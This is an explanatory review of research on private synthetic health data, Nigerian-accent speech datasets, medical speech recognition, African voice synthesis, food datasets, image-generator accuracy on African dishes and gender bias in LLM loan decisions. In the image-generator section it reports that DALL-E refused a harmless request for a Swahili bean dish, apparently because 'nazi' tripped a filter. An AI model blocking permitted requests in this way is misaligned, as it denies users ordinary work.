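Language models have done better with records that follow a patient over time. In *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data*, Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DP-SGD to train Google's Gemma 3 models on series of vital signs, serialised in much the same way as in DP-2Stage. AIM requires each patient's whole history to be in a single, very wide row, and it fails to preserve long-range patterns. A language model can generate the history one reading at a time. Their approach nearly halved the errors in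 changes between consecutive readings, compared with the leading methods based on noisy counts.

*PriTabICL* (2026) avoids retraining the language model. An existing differentially private method produces synthetic rows, and the model receives them as examples in its prompt when it makes a prediction.

### One table for every purpose

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that no synthetic table, however good the generator, can stay private and also give nearly the same result as the real data in every analysis.

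Their argument rests on a 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. Suppose that each of n patients has a secret yes-or-no fact, such as whether they have HIV. The number of positive patients in a chosen group gives an attacker one approximate equation about the secrets. With accurate enough counts for about n groups, the attacker can work out the secrets of most patients, whether the counts come from the hospital or from a synthetic table. DP can't remove this limit, but it lets the hospital choose how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

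Kulynych and colleagues conclude that synthetic data suit narrow purposes that the data owner knows in advance. They cite the 2020 United States census, for which the Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect individuals while preserving selected statistics, such as the population counts for drawing electoral districts. The European Health Data Space is a poor fit because it is meant to support many kinds of research that nobody can list beforehand. For such cases they recommend secure systems in which approved researchers analyse the real data. Synthetic data can be unnecessary even for a narrow purpose, since a hospital that knows exactly which results a researcher needs could compute and share those instead.

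The gene expression study shows how this can go wrong in practice. A hospital that tested only disease classification could have shared a table that misled anyone looking for the genes involved, and the recipients couldn't have detected the problem from the table itself. But the study doesn't prove the broader argument, because the GAN and RON-Gauss lost much of the biology even without DP. Scarce data and weak generators also contributed, and both could improve. Chen and colleagues expected more medical data to help. They also suggested generating data for one task at a time, which would mean no longer trying to preserve the biology.

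DP-2Stage is harder to justify by this standard because nobody can predict which of a table's statistics GPT-2 will preserve. For analyses that depend on counts of a few columns at a time, Kulynych and colleagues recommend AIM, which can guarantee both privacy and valid results.

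## Speech, food and loan data that represent African users

Afonja told Kliebenstein in 2022 that she was "both excited and cautious" about AI. Uses such as detecting birth asphyxia excite her, while biased systems and language models that fail on African languages make her cautious. She hopes to build "socially aware" tools, whose designers consider where people will use them. In much of her work outside privacy research, she tests existing systems on African voices, dishes and loan applicants, or collects the data those systems lack.

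### Collecting Nigerian accents

The Sauti Project, which Afonja leads at TRI AI, is named after the Swahili word for sound. Most free online courses are in English, and a Nigerian student may have to get used to an unfamiliar accent while learning a new subject. The project grew out of this difficulty. In *SautiLearn*, Afonja, Mbataku and colleagues (2021) proposed software that would play a lecture in an accent the student knows.

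TRI AI's *Sauti Project* has four parts. SautiDB collects recordings, SautiClean prepares them for research, SautiClassify identifies a speaker's accent, and SautiTranslate is meant to change speech from one accent to another.

For SautiDB, the team built a website that recorded visitors reading random sentences aloud. The 1,132 sentences came from CMU Arctic, a set that covers the sounds of English in balanced proportions. After a two-week social media campaign, the team had 1,615 recordings. Two members listened to all of them and rejected those with stutters, background singing or noise from a passing danfo, a Lagos minibus. Further checks left 919 recordings, about an hour of speech.

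It is unclear how many people these recordings represent. According to the dataset's public record, *SautiDB* (2023), the website had no login and assigned speaker IDs by browser session, so one person could have several IDs. Most of the speakers were Yoruba. The first version had no Hausa speakers, although Hausa is one of Nigeria's three most widely spoken languages. The team added Hausa speakers in February 2023, bringing the total to 1,137 recordings.

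In *Learning Nigerian accent embeddings from speech*, Afonja, Mudele and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model could tell Yoruba, Igbo and Edo accents apart. They left out the other accents because too few speakers had contributed. They started from wav2vec, a neural network that had learned general features of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Wav2vec turned each three-second clip into a series of numbers, which a second network condensed into one short list, called an embedding. A final layer used the embedding to predict the accent.

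The best version reached 69.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 64.6%. A model that used conventional sound features instead of wav2vec reached 41.4% accuracy. The embeddings of Yoruba and Edo speakers were closer to each other than to those of Igbo speakers, which fits the overlapping history of the Yoruba and Edo peoples.

These results are promising but uncertain. The test set was a tenth of a small collection, so each recording changed the score by about a percentage point. Guessing at random among three accents would be right a third of the time. Always answering "Yoruba" might do much better, but the team doesn't report that score. The team kept each speaker ID in only one part of the data so that the model couldn't succeed by recognising a voice from training, but someone with two IDs could still have ended up in more than one part.

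Translating accents proved harder. The first method the team tried, on existing recordings of American and Arabic speakers, changed the voice instead of the accent. The second worked when they used its developers' own models on a 45-minute lecture by an American professor. They then began to retrain it on SautiDB, but it needs about an hour of speech from one person, and they had about an hour in total from many people. When they wrote *SautiLearn*, they had not finished training the part that produces sound. They report "convincing performance" in the abstract but more fairly call the experiment inconclusive in the text.

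### Drug names and synthetic voices

By 2024 Afonja was working with much larger collections of accented English. Doctors increasingly dictate notes to speech recognition software, and a small mistake, such as "renal" for "adrenal", could harm a patient. *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech* (Afonja, Olatunji et al., 2024) tested 19 systems on 2,844 recordings of clinical English in 93 African accents. Afonja is the first of six authors and shares equal credit with Tobi Olatunji of Intron Health, the company that supplied the recordings and computing power.

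The usual measure of such systems is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

This treats "the" and "digoxin", a heart drug, as equally important, so the team also calculated the rate for medical terms alone. They had to find each term even when the transcript was garbled, as when one system turned "digoxin" into "dikod sin". Their program compares the correct term with every run of one, two or three words in the transcript and picks the most similar run.

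Nearly all the systems did worse on medical terms than on speech in general. OpenAI's Whisper-large had the lowest overall error rate of the 19 systems, but got 37.3% of all words wrong and 45.4% of the words in medical terms. It transcribed only 42.5% of drug names and other medication details exactly. Microsoft's commercial system had a higher overall error rate but transcribed 61.1% of these details exactly.

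The team then trained two of the open models further on accented speech, which reduced errors in medical terms by 25–34%. For the smaller Whisper-medium, the medical error rate fell from 48.7% to 36.5%. Its share of correct medication terms rose from 34.3% to 73.1%, though a doctor would still have to correct more than one in four.

The best Whisper model was trained on both clinical and everyday speech. Afonja and colleagues warn that training on everyday accented speech alone makes medical transcription worse. Their figures show this only for Whisper, whose overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 53.2%, while the other model improved. The medical error rates are approximate because Amazon's software, not a medical expert, identified the medical terms.

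Afonja is the sixth of nine authors on *1000 African Voices* (Ogun, Owodunni and colleagues, 2024), a study on the reverse task, turning text into speech. The team collected 136 hours of English from 747 paid speakers with 86 accents and used the recordings to retrain existing speech generators. They then created more than 200 artificial voices by averaging the numerical descriptions of two or three speakers of the same gender, country and accent, which brought the total close to the thousand in the title.

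Listeners rated how African the accent sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The best generator scored 2.31 before the extra training and 4.35 after it, close to the 4.49 for real recordings. Its speech also became harder to transcribe, with the word error rate rising from 13.8% to 19.2%. Ogun and colleagues blame noise in the recordings. Their transcription tool may also be part of the cause, since they used a version of Whisper, which had transcribed African accents poorly in the medical study.

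The generator conveyed a speaker's country better than a particular accent. Nigerian listeners rated it 4.24 for sounding Nigerian but 3.54 for matching the intended accent, and speech meant to sound Igbo could come out sounding Yoruba. Speakers from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa supplied 97.8% of the data, while Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Zambia had one speaker each.

Other groups have since gathered far more speech, in African languages as well as accented English. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) describes a project with 9,000 hours of conversation in 18 languages. In March 2026 Google released WAXAL, which covers 27 languages (Siyavora and Diack, *WAXAL*, 2026). SautiDB has only an hour of recordings, but it labels accents within Nigerian English, and a collection of speech in African languages doesn't replace that.

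### From ChowNet to World Wide Dishes

ChowNet was one of the first projects Afonja started with AI Saturdays Lagos. According to TechCabal, she modelled it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image recognition models. She told AI4D in 2019 that a visitor to Kenya should be able to photograph a meal and find out what it is. She also thought people's food helps others understand them.

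AI Saturdays Lagos' *CHOWNET* contains 118 food images with 99 different labels. Progress was slow because someone had to take and label every picture. An image can have several labels, but most dishes and ingredients can appear in only a few pictures, too few to train a reliable model from scratch. The collection is more useful for testing models trained on other data.

*The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes World Wide Dishes, a project that collected data from people around the world about the food they grew up with. Afonja is the third of 14 authors, after the two joint first authors. In April and May 2024, volunteers filled in an online form with a dish's local name, its ingredients, when people eat it and what they eat it with, and could add a photograph. Local "ambassadors" shared the form through their networks, and a leaderboard encouraged people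 to submit more dishes. The team made the website light enough for slow 2G phone connections, and about 62% of contributors used a mobile browser.

The volunteers supplied 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The team compared them with WorldCuisines, a collection of 2,414 dishes that other researchers had taken from Wikipedia and related sites, and found no match for 462 of the volunteers' dishes. The team counted only identical names as matches, so a different spelling could make a dish seem new. Elsewhere in the paper the team gives a more cautious figure of at least 415.

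A web-scraped collection can miss the variety within a Nigerian food such as pottage. In Nigeria, pottage is a category of food, like soup or stew, and the volunteers entered three kinds: adalu, úkwà and akìdì. WorldCuisines has one entry for pottage, compared with ten for Italian stuffed pasta. It assigns the pottage entry to many countries and illustrates it with a potato pottage with truffle.

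### How image generators drew the dishes

Magomere and colleagues then gave the names of dishes to three image generators: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used a simple prompt, as an ordinary user might. People from five African countries and the United States reviewed the pictures of their own country's food. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the correct dish.

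| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1 | 28.8 | 9.5 |
| Cameroon | 19.0 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Kenya | 22.8 | 39.3 | 16.2 |
| Nigeria | 18.0 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| South Africa | 31.9 | 54.1 | 16.4 |
| United States | 76.9 | 83.2 | 41.6 |

DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 for four of the six countries but slightly worse for Nigeria and Cameroon. Many of the wrong pictures showed a generic soup or stew with random vegetables. The generators also tended to put African food in rough clay bowls or on plates with vaguely "African" patterns, whereas the volunteers' photographs showed ordinary modern tableware. DALL-E refused some requests, including one for *maharagwe ya nazi*, kidney beans in coconut milk, presumably because *nazi*, the Swahili word for "coconut", is spelled like the English word "Nazi".

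Nigerian reviewers called 31.5% of their pictures disturbing, compared with 3.1% for American reviewers. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because each reviewer decided what "disturbing" meant. The Nigerians may have been stricter, since they also approved the image quality of only 58.9% of DALL-E 3's pictures, while Cameroonians approved 99.6%. Strictness is unlikely to explain the gap in correct dishes, which is large for all five African countries.

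The team also tried to automate the reviewing, since people can check only a small fraction of what these programs produce. They used a model called CLIP to score how well each picture matched descriptions such as "greasy" or "fine dining". CLIP associated both African and North American food with the negative descriptions, although the American reviewers had been mostly satisfied, so scores like these can't yet replace reviewers who know the food.

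That knowledge came from unpaid volunteers. The team added warnings and offered support only after some reviewers found the pictures distressing. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that projects like theirs can extract valuable data from communities that have little say in how it is later used. They tried to reduce this risk by discussing the dataset's purpose with the volunteers, but accept that this is not enough and intend to pay people if they expand the project.

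All three image generators date from 2022 or 2023, and current ones may well do better, but recent research on related tasks still finds gaps. At the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026), Atnafu Lambebo Tonja presented lessons from Afri-MCQA, a test that covers 15 African languages in 12 countries. Tonja reported that current models couldn't process speech in those languages, lacked cultural context and were worse at producing a culturally relevant answer than at recognising one.

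### Language models as loan officers

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) asked ten open language models to judge loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The models were four versions of Meta's Llama 3, four of Google's Gemma 2, and two of FinMA, which its developers had trained further on financial tasks. Afonja is one of the paper's three joint first authors, and Fritz, her doctoral adviser, is a co-author.

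The team measured fairness between men and women in two ways:

statistical parity gap = Pr[approved | man] − Pr[approved | woman]

equality of opportunity gap = Pr[approved | creditworthy man] − Pr[approved | creditworthy woman]

The first gap compares approval rates for all men and women who applied, while the second includes only applicants who were creditworthy according to the data. If a bank approves 80% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women, the second gap is 0.10. A negative gap means that men are approved less often.

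The loan applications came as tables, so the team first had to serialise them as text. They compared computer formats such as JSON with more natural ones such as GReaT, which Afonja also used in DP-2Stage, and LIFT, which writes a full sentence about the applicant. GReaT and LIFT raised F1 in some cases but tended to widen the gap between men and women. No format was best for every model and dataset. For instance, LIFT worked best for the largest Llama model on the Ghanaian data, while FinMA did best on the German data with plainer lists and text.

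With JSON and no worked examples, none of the ten models had a higher F1 than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the team fitted to past applications. Many did no better than a program that approved everyone or rejected everyone. The comparison slightly favours logistic regression, because the language models had seen no past decisions, but a bank would normally have such records and could use the simpler method.

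The team then added two, four, six or eight past applications and their outcomes to the prompt, half from men and half from women. This raised F1 by 4.9–59.6% relative to the score without examples, so a model that started at 50 would end up between about 52 and 80. The effect on fairness was unpredictable, even though the examples were balanced by gender. With eight examples, the equality of opportunity gap exceeded 0.10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data.

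Azime and colleagues conclude that financial training may amplify gender bias, partly because one FinMA model had a gap of 0.16 on the German data. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version, which performed best on the American data, had a gap of 0.17 there. These figures are weak evidence of bias. The team also tested a program that guessed at random without using gender, and its gaps of 0.38 on the German data and 0.35 on the American data were larger than any language model's in the same test. Each test set had fewer than 300 applicants, with fewer women than men, so chance alone can produce a wide gap.

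A gap of zero isn't necessarily a good result either. The smallest Llama model, in its basic version, had no gap on any of the three datasets, but a program that rejected every applicant would also have no gap. Azime and colleagues found that the language models often gave everyone the same answer, which would explain the zeros.

The study can't show how lending differs between the three countries, because it uses one dataset for each and the datasets record different things. The American data, for example, leave out the applicant's age. The team also left out commercial models, and newer ones may be more accurate. They advise lenders to keep using well-tested statistical models, and to treat a language model's answer only as support for a decision until the model is clearly more accurate and fairer.
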